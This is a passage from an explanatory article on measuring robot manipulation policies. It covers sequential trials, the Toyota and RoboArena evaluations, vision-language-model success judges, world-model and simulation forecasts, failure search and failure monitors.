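| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8 |
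| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different VLAs | 68%, 76% | 100 | no verdict |

The method saves the most trials when the difference is large. It can also compare one policy under two conditions, as in the second row. But a test that stops after eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of the difference, and tests that stop early tend to exaggerate it. An owner would learn that the robot does worse with a new towel and mug, but not whether it will succeed 10% or 50% of the time.

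### What a careful trial looks like

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) reports one of the most careful robot evaluations so far, which used sequential tests. A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many tasks, here on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team tested whether such a model, after further training on one task, does better than a policy trained on that task alone.

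The operators did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They ran every policy once, in random order, on each starting arrangement of the objects before moving on to the next, so a gradual change in daylight would affect all the policies about equally. To restore an arrangement, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched a picture of the desired scene laid over it.

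The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, for a total of 1,800 trials, and usually 200 times in simulation. Because they were comparing several policies, they used a stricter significance threshold for each pair. Three policies form three pairs, so the threshold for each pair has to be about 1.7% to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

Averaged over tasks, the large model with further training beat the single-task policies in both normal and deliberately altered conditions. It also needed less data. For setting a breakfast table, training the large model on 15% of the demonstrations gave better results than training a new policy on all of them.

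It was often unclear which policy was better at an individual task. On 16 simulated tasks from the large model's original training, the model was clearly better on three, clearly worse on one and not clearly different on the other twelve, despite 200 attempts per policy. In altered conditions, it was clearly better on ten.

It was clearly worse in normal conditions on only one task, turning a cup upside down. It succeeded in 33.5% of 200 attempts, and in 89 of them the robot never left its starting pose. This freezing disappeared when the team altered the conditions. Anyone who assumed that unfamiliar conditions can only make a policy worse would have predicted the opposite.

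Even these results don't give a buyer a success rate she can rely on. The Toyota team made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. It notes that a wider range of starting arrangements or a different number of demonstrations would shift the rates. The uncertainty estimates also apply only to the networks tested and leave out the variation between training runs. After the trials, the team discovered an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have affected the large model's results and which more trials would not have revealed.

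### Ranking policies across many laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks, whereas the Toyota team controlled the conditions closely. All the evaluators use the same type of arm. A central server assigns two policies without identifying them. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from matching starting conditions. She then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, states which she preferred and explains why.

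The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a number θ and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

This ignores the task, although a task that is very easy or impossible for both policies gives little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add hidden groups of tasks. The groups differ in difficulty, and each policy can be stronger or weaker than usual on a given group.

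RoboArena tested seven policies with 612 pairwise comparisons. To get a reference ranking, it also ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 attempts in total. The pairwise method came closer to this reference than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This result somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking uses the same scenes and tasks as the pairwise comparisons, while the conventional test used its own.

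RoboArena has grown since then. The data vendor Claru lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 attempts for the July release in its *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that by June the start-up Spirit AI had taken first place with 1,924 points, ahead of two Nvidia policies with 1,881 and 1,763.

That lead may not last. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by a former robotics competition organiser, reports that some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. This can distort a ranking if teams choose which comparisons to complete. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons, and the post calls Spirit's position low-confidence.

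If the points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, a 43-point lead means evaluators would prefer Spirit's policy to the runner-up about 56% of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split by direct comparison would take more than 500 trials.

The lead also reveals nothing about how often either robot succeeds. Suppose that evaluators always prefer a success to a failure and otherwise toss a coin. If the outcomes are independent, then

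P(A preferred to B) = 1/2 + (p_A − p_B)/2

A 56% preference therefore corresponds to a 12-point difference in success rate, which could mean 98% against 86% or 13% against 1%. The vase's owner might accept success rates like the first pair but certainly not the second. A version of π0-FAST was the strongest of the seven policies in the 2025 trials, but Nvidia's leaderboard for the simulated RoboLab benchmark lists π0-FAST with 98 successes in 420 attempts, or 23%.

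Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently, so their choices between tied policies weren't random. Like the people betting in the earlier experiment, they may favor smooth movement even when it doesn't make success more likely.

A ranking across hundreds of scenes can help a buyer choose between policies, but she can't use it to predict what happens when she raises her table, because the evaluators change the scene, task and lighting together. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend smaller, controlled tests alongside RoboArena. They also use a language model to summarise each policy's strengths and weaknesses by type of task, but a summary such as "weak at tool use" doesn't give a success rate for one kitchen.

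### Who decides what counts as success?

Everything so far assumes that people can tell a success from a failure, but they don't always agree. In the Toyota study, a separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases. That hardly matters when comparing 56% with 92%, but it is more than twice the 1% failure rate in a claim of 99% reliability. A single overlooked failure among 299 attempts would invalidate the claim.

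The measured success rate also depends on the rule for ending an attempt. The Toyota robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each attempt at a time limit, whereas a human operator decided when to end the real ones. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to a level similar to the simulated one. An owner who doesn't mind waiting would prefer a success rate measured under the operator's rule.

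Since watching recordings takes time, developers increasingly use vision-language models to judge whether a robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, including RoboArena. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The test didn't include the strongest models of September 2026, so a more accurate one may already exist.

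The judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. None scored above 0.60 on a collection of assembly tasks. In the recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected by hand, the model they studied most closely tended to report success when the outcome was unclear. In one, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

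Five of the judges were specially trained to detect robot failures, and all five scored lower than the general models they were built from, two of them only marginally. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the recordings in that test were failures, so a judge that labeled every recording a failure would have scored nearly as well. On a balanced set of 60 recordings from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

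More trials don't correct a judge's errors. Let a be the share of successes that a judge recognises and b the share of failures. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report, on average,

r = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

A judge with a = 0.90 and b = 0.64 has a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and, like the inspected model, is biased towards reporting success. If a robot succeeds half the time, this judge will report a success rate of 63%. Running the robot a thousand times narrows the interval around 63% but doesn't correct the bias.

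The judge's errors also multiply the measured difference between two policies' success rates by a + b − 1, which is 0.54 here. True success rates of 70% and 80% are measured as about 74% and 79%, so telling the policies apart takes about 960 attempts per policy instead of 290. At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the multiplier falls to 0.20. A developer who knows a and b can correct the estimate, but has to measure them on her own robot and task, because Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the collections.

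Navasardyan and colleagues achieved a modest improvement by having a model mark the part of the image that would show the outcome, then giving the judge only that part. This corrected 223 wrong verdicts but introduced 160 new errors, and balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average. A majority vote of the three best judges gave a similarly small improvement and roughly tripled the cost.

### Partial credit

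A success rate treats a robot that drops the last apple slice the same as one that never moves. The Toyota team therefore also divided each long task into milestones, such as "robot grasped the apple", and recorded the share the robot reached, which provided more information per attempt. On five difficult real-world tasks, success rates distinguished the large model from the single-task policy on two, while milestone scores from the same attempts distinguished them on four.

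Progress scores help compare policies and find the step at which a robot gets stuck, but an average score doesn't show how often the robot finishes the task. An average of 50% could come from a robot that finishes half its attempts and never starts the others, or from one that always stops halfway. A robot that carries a vase across the room but drops it in front of the shelf fails the task, yet scores highly because it has reached most of the milestones.

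## Can failures be predicted without running the robot?

Nobody can test a robot in every condition it might meet, so researchers are trying to forecast success rates without new attempts. Some edit photographs of the scene, some generate video of the robot at work, and some build a physics simulation. Others use a simulation to search for conditions in which the policy fails. All these methods depend on some data from real robots, and most are better at comparing policies or conditions than at estimating a success rate.

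### Forecasting from edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues' five-step method, RoboART, assumes that a policy is likely to fail when its network represents a scene very differently from the scenes in its training data, even if the scene looks ordinary to a person.

1. The tester lists possible changes and writes an editing instruction for each, such as adding a large black bin at the edge of the mat.
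2. An image generator makes each change in photographs taken at the start of normal attempts. It produces four versions of every photograph, and a vision-language model picks the best one or discards all four.
3. The policy's network processes the edited photograph. The software reads out the network's internal representation of it, called an embedding, which is a list of numbers from which the policy computes its movements. In one of the two policies tested, the list has 512 numbers.
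4. The software compares this embedding with those of normal photographs and averages the distances to the nearest few (five for one policy, ten for the other).
5. If the average exceeds a threshold, the photograph counts as unusual. The forecast success rate is 1 minus the share of unusual photographs.

The distance in step 4 is the cosine distance. For two embeddings u and v it is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

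which is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold using normal photographs that the policy did not train on. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such cut-offs, so that the share of these photographs counted as unusual matches the policy's known failure rate under normal conditions. For a policy that succeeds in 65% of normal attempts, the tester scores 100 normal photographs, sets the threshold so that 35 of them count as unusual, and then applies the same threshold to the edited photographs. The shares in this table are invented.

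| Change to the 100 photographs | Unusual | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 65% |
| Potted plant added | 40 | 60% |
| Striped tablecloth | 62 | 38% |
| Orange light | 85 | 15% |

The first row is correct because the threshold was set to match the totals, but the 35 unusual photographs aren't necessarily from the failed attempts. RoboART therefore forecasts the success rate under a condition, not the outcome of a single attempt.

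Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts with more than 500 attempts on a real robot arm. The twelve changes were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four objects that partly hid others, a person near the table and a different table height. The forecast success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between forecast and measured order were 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART also correctly forecast that the changed table height would reduce performance more than the person's presence would.

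The measured rates are uncertain because each comes from only about 20 attempts. If the true rate is 50%, even a perfect forecast would appear to miss by about 9 points on average, so an average error of 10 points is about as good as this test could show. An average error of 19 points is twice what chance would produce, although Majumdar and colleagues consider it roughly within the noise too. Every forecast depends on the normal success rate, which they estimated from 30 attempts, with a margin of about 17 points either way. Error in that estimate could explain part of the excess.

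They also used the forecasts to decide what to teach the first policy next. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations, taking around an hour, for each of the three conditions with the lowest forecasts (blue light, a blue background and the changed table height). After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in these conditions, and two to five times as often under other colours of light and background, without new demonstrations for those colours. Such multiples can make small gains look large when the starting rate is low, since doubling 10% gives only 20%. Three hours of demonstrations from other conditions might also have helped, so this result is weaker evidence for the forecasts than the comparison with real attempts.

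### What one starting image leaves out

RoboART uses only the first image of each attempt, so its forecast stays the same if an object is replaced with a heavier one that looks identical. The robot that froze with its gripper on a drawer handle would also have started from a normal-looking image. Nothing in that image shows whether the gripper will slip or whether the policy can recover if it does.

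The method can also be too pessimistic, because a policy may cope well with an unusual image. To check how closely unusual images and failures go together, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the edited photographs with real ones from the changed scenes. The average errors were then 20 and 21 points. These results are noisier because the check used about 20 photographs per condition instead of 100, but they don't suggest that more realistic editing alone would make the forecasts accurate.

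The editing also has flaws. When the image generator changes the colour of the light, it leaves the shadows unchanged. It edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added bin can have a different shape in each view.

Majumdar and colleagues suggest using images from several moments of an attempt. But the later images depend on what the robot does in the changed scene, so a tester who doesn't run the robot has to predict them.

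### Running a policy inside a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts future camera images from the current image and the robot's actions. To test a policy in one, the tester supplies a starting image and an instruction. The policy outputs a chunk of actions, and the world model generates the images the cameras would record as the robot carried out those actions. The policy then chooses its next actions from these images, and the loop repeats until the attempt ends. A person or a vision-language model watches the resulting video and judges whether the robot succeeded. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, the estimated success rate includes the errors of both the world model and the judge.

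Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built such a system at Google DeepMind. They further trained Veo 2, the company's video generator, on robot recordings to generate the views from all four robot cameras together. To change a scene, they edit the overhead photograph with an image generator, then use another version of Veo to create matching views for the other three cameras. They compared the system's predictions with more than 1,600 real attempts by eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks.

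In familiar scenes, the system ranked the eight versions accurately. The team then changed the scenes in four ways, adding a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, the system predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The team recreated these scenes with real props and found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

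That correlation is encouraging, but it rests on only four kinds of change, and with so few points, unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones in both familiar and changed scenes. An owner could learn from such a test that an unfamiliar object is a bigger risk than a new tablecloth, but not whether the robot succeeds often enough to be left alone with the vase.

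The generated videos also show how a policy fails, which RoboART's forecasts don't. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy moved towards a banana instead. Many failures with unfamiliar objects were like this.

Each test lasted eight seconds, far too short for folding laundry. Veo also simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Human judges scored all the videos, so the method saved robot time but still required human work.

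### World models that are too optimistic

Other world models give success rates that are too high, so a tester can't apply the same correction to all of them. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two of these models with a real robot, using three policies and three tasks, and the policies succeeded more often in both models than on the robot. The evidence is limited, with five real attempts per policy and task, but a larger comparison found the same bias.

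*DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, with a physics simulator as the reference. The baseline model often showed a robot completing the task after a failed grasp. The line that best fits its results is

predicted success rate = 0.919 × reference rate + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeds would receive a success rate of about 9%. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed almost all of the overall bias.

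A likely reason for this optimism is that robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so a world model learns little about what happens after a mistake. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing world models on successful and failed attempts by real robots. On most measures, the generated videos were less accurate for the failures.

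They trained their own model, HF-WM, further to correct this. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early or moving the hand off course. No video existed of what these altered actions would have caused, so the model generated four possible versions, and two automated scorers rated how well each followed the actions and how physically plausible it was. Before this training, the model showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper let go, whereas afterwards it showed the cup falling.

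### Forecasts that start from recorded actions

HF-WM has produced some of the closest agreement with real robots so far. Tu and colleagues tested it on six policies from RoboArena, using 90 sessions in which all six had attempted the same task. GPT-5 judged the videos HF-WM generated. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

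But HF-WM generated the video for each session from the starting image and the actions the policy had already produced, so the policies did not act inside the world model. This makes prediction easier because the actions contain clues about the outcome. A robot that has dropped a cup may reach down again, whereas one that has put the cup away may retreat. A small error in a generated image also can't cause the policy to make a wrong movement, because all the movements are already fixed.

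The result is good evidence that HF-WM can predict the consequences of known actions. It doesn't show how a policy will behave in a kitchen where nobody has run it, because no recorded actions exist for that kitchen. DreamTrue's comparison also used recorded action sequences. In the Veo system, by contrast, the policy reacted to the generated images, which is the harder test and the one that matters to an owner.

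The average error of 2.4 points can also hide wrong predictions for individual sessions. If a robot succeeded in 45 of 90 sessions, a world model could misclassify ten successes as failures and ten failures as successes and still predict the correct success rate of 50%.

### Why ranking six policies is easier

*GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of how to build world models for testing policies, uses the correlation between predicted and real success rates across policies as its central measure. This correlation measures what a developer needs when choosing between policies, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the same world model would predict one policy's success rate under a new condition.

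A correlation does not measure errors that affect all policies in the same way. Suppose six policies really succeed 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85% of the time, and a world model predicts half of each rate. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, but the predictions are on average about 24 percentage points too low.

Second, policies often differ a lot from each other, and large differences are easy to detect. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of s and the prediction errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of e, the correlation is about

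r = s / √(s² + e²)

When a world model's predicted success rates are off by 10 points and the policies' actual rates differ by 25, the correlation (r) between predicted and actual rates is 0.93. If the same model compares conditions whose success rates differ by only 5 points, r falls to 0.45, although its errors are no larger.

One unusual policy can be enough to produce a high correlation. *AnyRank* (2026) compared seven RoboArena policies, one of which performed very differently from the rest. With that policy included, preliminary tests agreed well with the real results. But neither runs in a world model nor 20 real attempts predicted the order of the other six policies well. The difference from HF-WM's result may also come from the scenes, since AnyRank's world-model runs used 40 randomly chosen scenes, whereas Tu and colleagues compared real and generated attempts in the same sessions.

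*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 between predicted and real success rates. It too had the advantage of varied policies, since it deliberately included ones with a wide range of success rates and ways of failing.

Third, a new condition may be unfamiliar to the world model as well as to the policy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldFailBench* with seven world models. They looked for pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded much less often in one than in the other, for instance because a basket stood in a slightly different place. They then ran the policy in both scenes inside each world model and compared its success rates with those from a physics simulator.

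In one set of tasks, 95.2% of the responses understated the change in success rate. For example, if a policy's success rate falls from 90% to 30% when the basket moves, a world model might show a fall from 85% to 70%. The developer would conclude that the basket's position hardly matters and that the policy's operating envelope is wider than it is.

The world models also mispredicted how the policies fail. Zhang and colleagues separated failures of planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, from failures of execution, such as dropping the right one. The predicted frequencies of these two types were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the world model. Even the world model that best tracked the policies' success rates did poorly at predicting the stage of a task where each policy tended to fail. A developer who relied on it might collect more demonstrations of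 the wrong step.

### Physics simulation

A physics simulator calculates movements and contact forces from programmed shapes, masses and friction instead of learning them from video. A tester can therefore make an object heavier without changing its appearance, a change RoboART can't represent. Objects also don't appear from nowhere, and the program can check whether a cup is on a shelf without a judge watching a video.

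Testing a robot policy in simulation requires building a simulated world first. For a policy that relies on camera images, Majumdar and colleagues estimate that an accurate simulation of a new environment can take months. X Square Robot adjusted its simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres when given the same commands. It also prepared more than 12,000 rigid objects for the simulated table. The company checked that a simulated gripper could grasp, carry and release each object the robot was meant to move before including it.

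Even so, the simulator relies on estimates of many physical properties. X Square Robot's software usually estimates an object's mass from its volume and assigns friction by rough class of material, based partly on the object's appearance. A wet mug may look the same as a dry one but be much more slippery.

The correlation of 0.84 that the company reports between simulated and real scores is high enough to be useful, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the best straight-line forecast based on the simulated ones would still have errors with a standard deviation of

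25 × √(1 − 0.84²) = 14 points

Drawing that line also requires real scores to fit it to.

How well a simulator agrees with reality also depends on the range of conditions. *AnyRank*, which covers both RoboArena and tasks from the Toyota team's study of large behaviour models, concludes that existing simulators and video world models predict real performance only weakly when the starting conditions are many and varied. Conditions in a home are closer to these than to those on a carefully matched laboratory table.

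### Searching for failures

Even in simulation, a tester can't try every combination of conditions. If failures cluster in a few combinations, a search that learns from earlier results will find more failures than random testing.

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) built more than one version of such a search for a simulated robot that has to pick up one of seven objects.

1. The program generates a set of candidate scenes, which differ in the object, its position and its orientation. It runs the policy in the one that differs most from all the scenes tested so far.
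2. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains a random forest, a simple learned classifier made of many decision trees, to estimate the probability of failure in any scene.
3. It generates new candidates, some of them close to earlier failures, and gives each a score.
4. It runs the policy in the scene with the highest score, adds the result to its data, trains the forest again and returns to step 3.

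The score is

α × (estimated probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance from scenes already tested)

with the distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α rises from near 0 to 0.85 during the search. The program therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on scenes where it expects failures, without ever ignoring novelty completely.

The table shows the share of scenes in which each policy failed. The last column gives the result of the most successful search method for each policy. Kanwal and colleagues ran each search on 200 scenes and repeated it ten times.

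| Policy | Random scenes | Scenes chosen only for novelty | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing scenes only for their novelty hardly helped, so nearly all of the improvement came from learning where failures occur. Failures in this simulation therefore follow a pattern that a simple program can learn from fewer than 200 attempts. The failures also remained varied, with nearly every object involved in at least one. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so there was little to search for.

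Kanwal and colleagues describe the result for GR00T-N1.6 as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate fell because the search gave more weight to conditions in which the policy already did poorly. In the notation introduced earlier, the average success rate is the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all conditions, and the search changed w(c) but not p(c).

A search for failures can record a much higher failure rate than the robot has in everyday use. For example, a policy might always fail in one corner of the table, where 2% of everyday attempts take place, and fail 5% of the time elsewhere. Its everyday failure rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%. A search that spends 60% of its attempts in that corner will record a failure rate of 62%. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on where the search concentrated its attempts, and an owner who took it as a forecast might reject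 a fairly reliable robot.

If the search drew each condition with a known probability q(c), a tester could recover the everyday rate by weighting each result by w(c)/q(c). FATE-VLA always picks the candidate with the best score, so no such probability is available. A tester could instead apply the trained random forest to scenes drawn from everyday use and average its estimates. Before relying on those estimates, the tester would need to check their calibration on fresh random scenes, because the forest learned from a very uneven sample.

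*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for failures by making small changes to an object's shape until a policy fails. Its grasping tests started with 22 household objects that a grasping program could already pick up at least a quarter of the time. A vision-language model chose which parts of an object to deform, and its choices caused a severe drop in performance in fewer rounds than manual selection did, without deforming the objects more. For an owner, this means that a robot that can pick up one mug may fail with another whose handle is slightly different.

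Choromanski and colleagues used their Veo system to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request, used a language model to filter out the unsuitable ones, and ran the policy in the generated video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Finding such cases in video first is much safer than finding them with a person at the table. Two confirmed examples don't show how often the robot would do this, but a developer may want to fix such behaviour however rare it is.

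### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the main methods. None of the studies tested whether a method can predict the outcome of a single future attempt.

| Method | Level of prediction | Agreement or result | Main cost | Real-robot data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboART | Success rate under a visible change | Average error of 10 and 19 points | Editing images | Normal photographs and the normal success rate |
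| Veo, with the policy reacting | Order of policies and of kinds of change | Correlation of 0.86 over four changes; rates too low | Generating and judging video | Large set of robot recordings |
| HF-WM, with recorded actions | Average success over known sessions | Correlation of 0.983; average error of 2.4 points | Generating and judging video | Recordings, plus the actions from each session |
| X Square Robot's simulator | Average success, or success under a chosen condition | Correlation of 0.84 for overall scores | Building and calibrating the simulation | Measurements of the arm and real scores for comparison |
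| FATE-VLA | Conditions likely to cause failure | 60 to 74% failures, against 36 to 54% at random (without OpenVLA) | Hundreds of simulated attempts | None beyond what the simulator needs |

The errors and correlations aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different policies and tasks, and FATE-VLA's figures come entirely from simulation. RoboART is the only method in the table with a published average error for a single policy under new conditions on a real robot. Its forecasts cover only changes visible in the first image.

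A developer can correct a biased world model or simulator with a small number of real attempts. She runs the policy in many simulated scenes, then repeats some of them on the robot from the same starting positions. Her estimate is

average simulated success + average of (real result − simulated result) over the repeated scenes

where each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second term removes the simulator's average bias, as long as the repeated scenes are a random sample of the simulated ones.

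How much robot time this saves depends on how often the real and simulated results agree on the same scene. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the variance of a single real result is 0.25. If the two results agree in 90% of scenes, and the policy succeeds only in simulation as often as it succeeds only on the robot, the variance of their difference is 0.10. With plenty of simulated attempts, the developer then needs only 40% as many real ones for the same precision. At 75% agreement, the variance is 0.25 again and this simple correction saves no robot time.

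Correlations across policies don't show whether a world model and the real robot agree on individual attempts. *Physical AI* makes the same point about WorldEval, an earlier world-model test that compares the average results of four policies, not their individual attempts. The survey also warns that developers may have to repeat such checks whenever they update the policy, because the new version can steer the robot into situations where nobody has compared the world model with reality.

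## Can a robot tell that it is about to fail?

Once a robot starts moving, it produces evidence that wasn't available beforehand, such as the images it records, the movements it plans and the internal state of the network that plans them. A failure monitor is a program that turns this evidence into a score and raises an alarm when the score gets too high, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. The alarm applies only to the attempt under way, so it doesn't help an owner decide whether to ask the robot to move the vase.

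### What the monitors measure

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure monitor that uses a VLA's hidden state, a list of numbers from the last layer before the network computes an action. A small second network converts each hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. One version of the monitor adds these numbers up during the run, so its score can only rise. Another keeps a memory of earlier hidden states and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Both learn from past runs of several tasks, with each run labeled only as a success or failure. The idea came from plotting the hidden states of π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks. Hidden states from failed runs gathered in one region, whatever the task, and when the robot dropped a pot halfway through a run, its hidden states moved into that region.

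Researchers often compare monitors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. SAFE's better version averaged 78% on simulated tasks it had not trained on, but no monitor in the comparison scored above 64% on unfamiliar tasks with a real arm. The real robot's failures did not gather in one region, perhaps because its tasks were more varied.

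Other monitors look for disagreement between successive plans. A policy replans before it has finished a chunk of actions, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. STAC, a monitor by Agia and others, measures how well they agree where they overlap. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that STAC draws 256 possible chunks at every step, compares them with those from the previous step, and adds up the differences, so a policy that keeps changing its plan gets a high score. STAC doesn't need examples of failure, but in Xu, Nguyen and colleagues' tests it took 1.45 seconds per step, about 40 times as long as their own monitor.

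Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, avoid this cost by using only the chunk that the policy produces anyway. If two successive chunks share m actions of D numbers each, the disagreement is

(1/(m × D)) × sum of |new action − old action|² over the shared actions

A small network combines this value with the size of the planned movements, the elapsed time and the task description, and outputs a probability of failure. It needs no access to the policy's hidden states, so it also works with a policy whose developer keeps them secret. Using only the first quarter of each run, it reached an AUC of 71 to 76% on unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 59 to 71% for one version of SAFE.

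A robot can also fail without changing its plan. The one that froze with its gripper on a drawer handle probably kept planning to stay still, which would give it a low disagreement score. Agia pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing, which could catch such cases.

FAIL-Detect, the monitor by Xu and colleagues, measures how far an observation is from the training data and learns only from successful demonstrations. In its most reliable version, a network learns to transform normal observations (image features and joint positions) into random noise that follows a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to end up far from the centre of the curve, and its score is the square of its distance from the centre. With the best of several scores in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real tasks, folding a towel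 and cleaning up a spill. These averages somewhat overstate the monitor's accuracy, because the best score was chosen after the results were known.

An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, which is a problem for monitors that use unfamiliarity to predict when a general-purpose robot will fail. Park, Li and colleagues tested the same distance score on OpenVLA in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). Its balanced accuracy was 65.8% on tasks the monitor had trained on and 54.5% on new ones, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

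### Setting the alarm

A score becomes an alarm only when somebody chooses a threshold. Most of these monitors use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from past successful runs. Suppose that the owner has 50 such runs, none of them used to train the monitor, and will accept false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. The program finds the highest score in each run, sorts the 50 values and uses the 46th smallest as the threshold. For n runs and a limit of α, the position in the sorted list is

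(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

which here is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46.

If the next successful run is like the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with theirs. Five of these places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. This chance doesn't depend on how good the monitor is or how its scores are distributed.

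The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the owner might have recorded. With any one set, the false-alarm rate could easily be from 3 to 19%. A stricter limit also takes more successful runs, with at least 9 needed for a 10% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit.

ActProbe uses a single threshold for the whole run. SAFE and FAIL-Detect let the threshold vary with time, because the score may rise at certain moments even when nothing is wrong, such as when the gripper closes. To build such a threshold, FAIL-Detect averages the scores of some successful runs at each moment. It then measures the farthest that each remaining successful run strays from this average, and sets a margin wide enough to contain all but a permitted share of those runs.

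The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs. A monitor that scored each run at random would also meet it, yet would miss about 90% of failures. The guarantee also no longer holds when new runs differ from the earlier ones, for example because the owner bought a different lamp or asked for a new task.

### How much warning does an alarm give?

Simulated runs in LIBERO end when the robot succeeds or runs out of time, so failed runs last longest and a timer can detect them. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that elapsed time alone identified every failure in one group of tasks, with false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. But a timer detects a failure only after a successful robot would usually have finished. When the researchers cut every run to the length of the shortest one, as *SAFE* also does, the timer's AUC dropped to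 50%, which is no better than chance.

The original version of STAC warns too late by this standard. The table gives average times, in simulation steps, from Xu and colleagues' tests under normal conditions.

| Simulated task | Length of a successful run | STAC's alarm, fixed threshold | STAC's alarm, time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a rod | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Pass a hammer between arms | 469 | 655 | 313 |
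| Assemble a tool frame | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Move a can to a bin | 116 | 384 | 306 |

FAIL-Detect's main score usually triggered an alarm before a successful run would have ended. With a time-varying threshold, the alarm came after 61 to 79% of the length of a successful run on three tasks. On the can task, it still came far too late and was less accurate than without that threshold.

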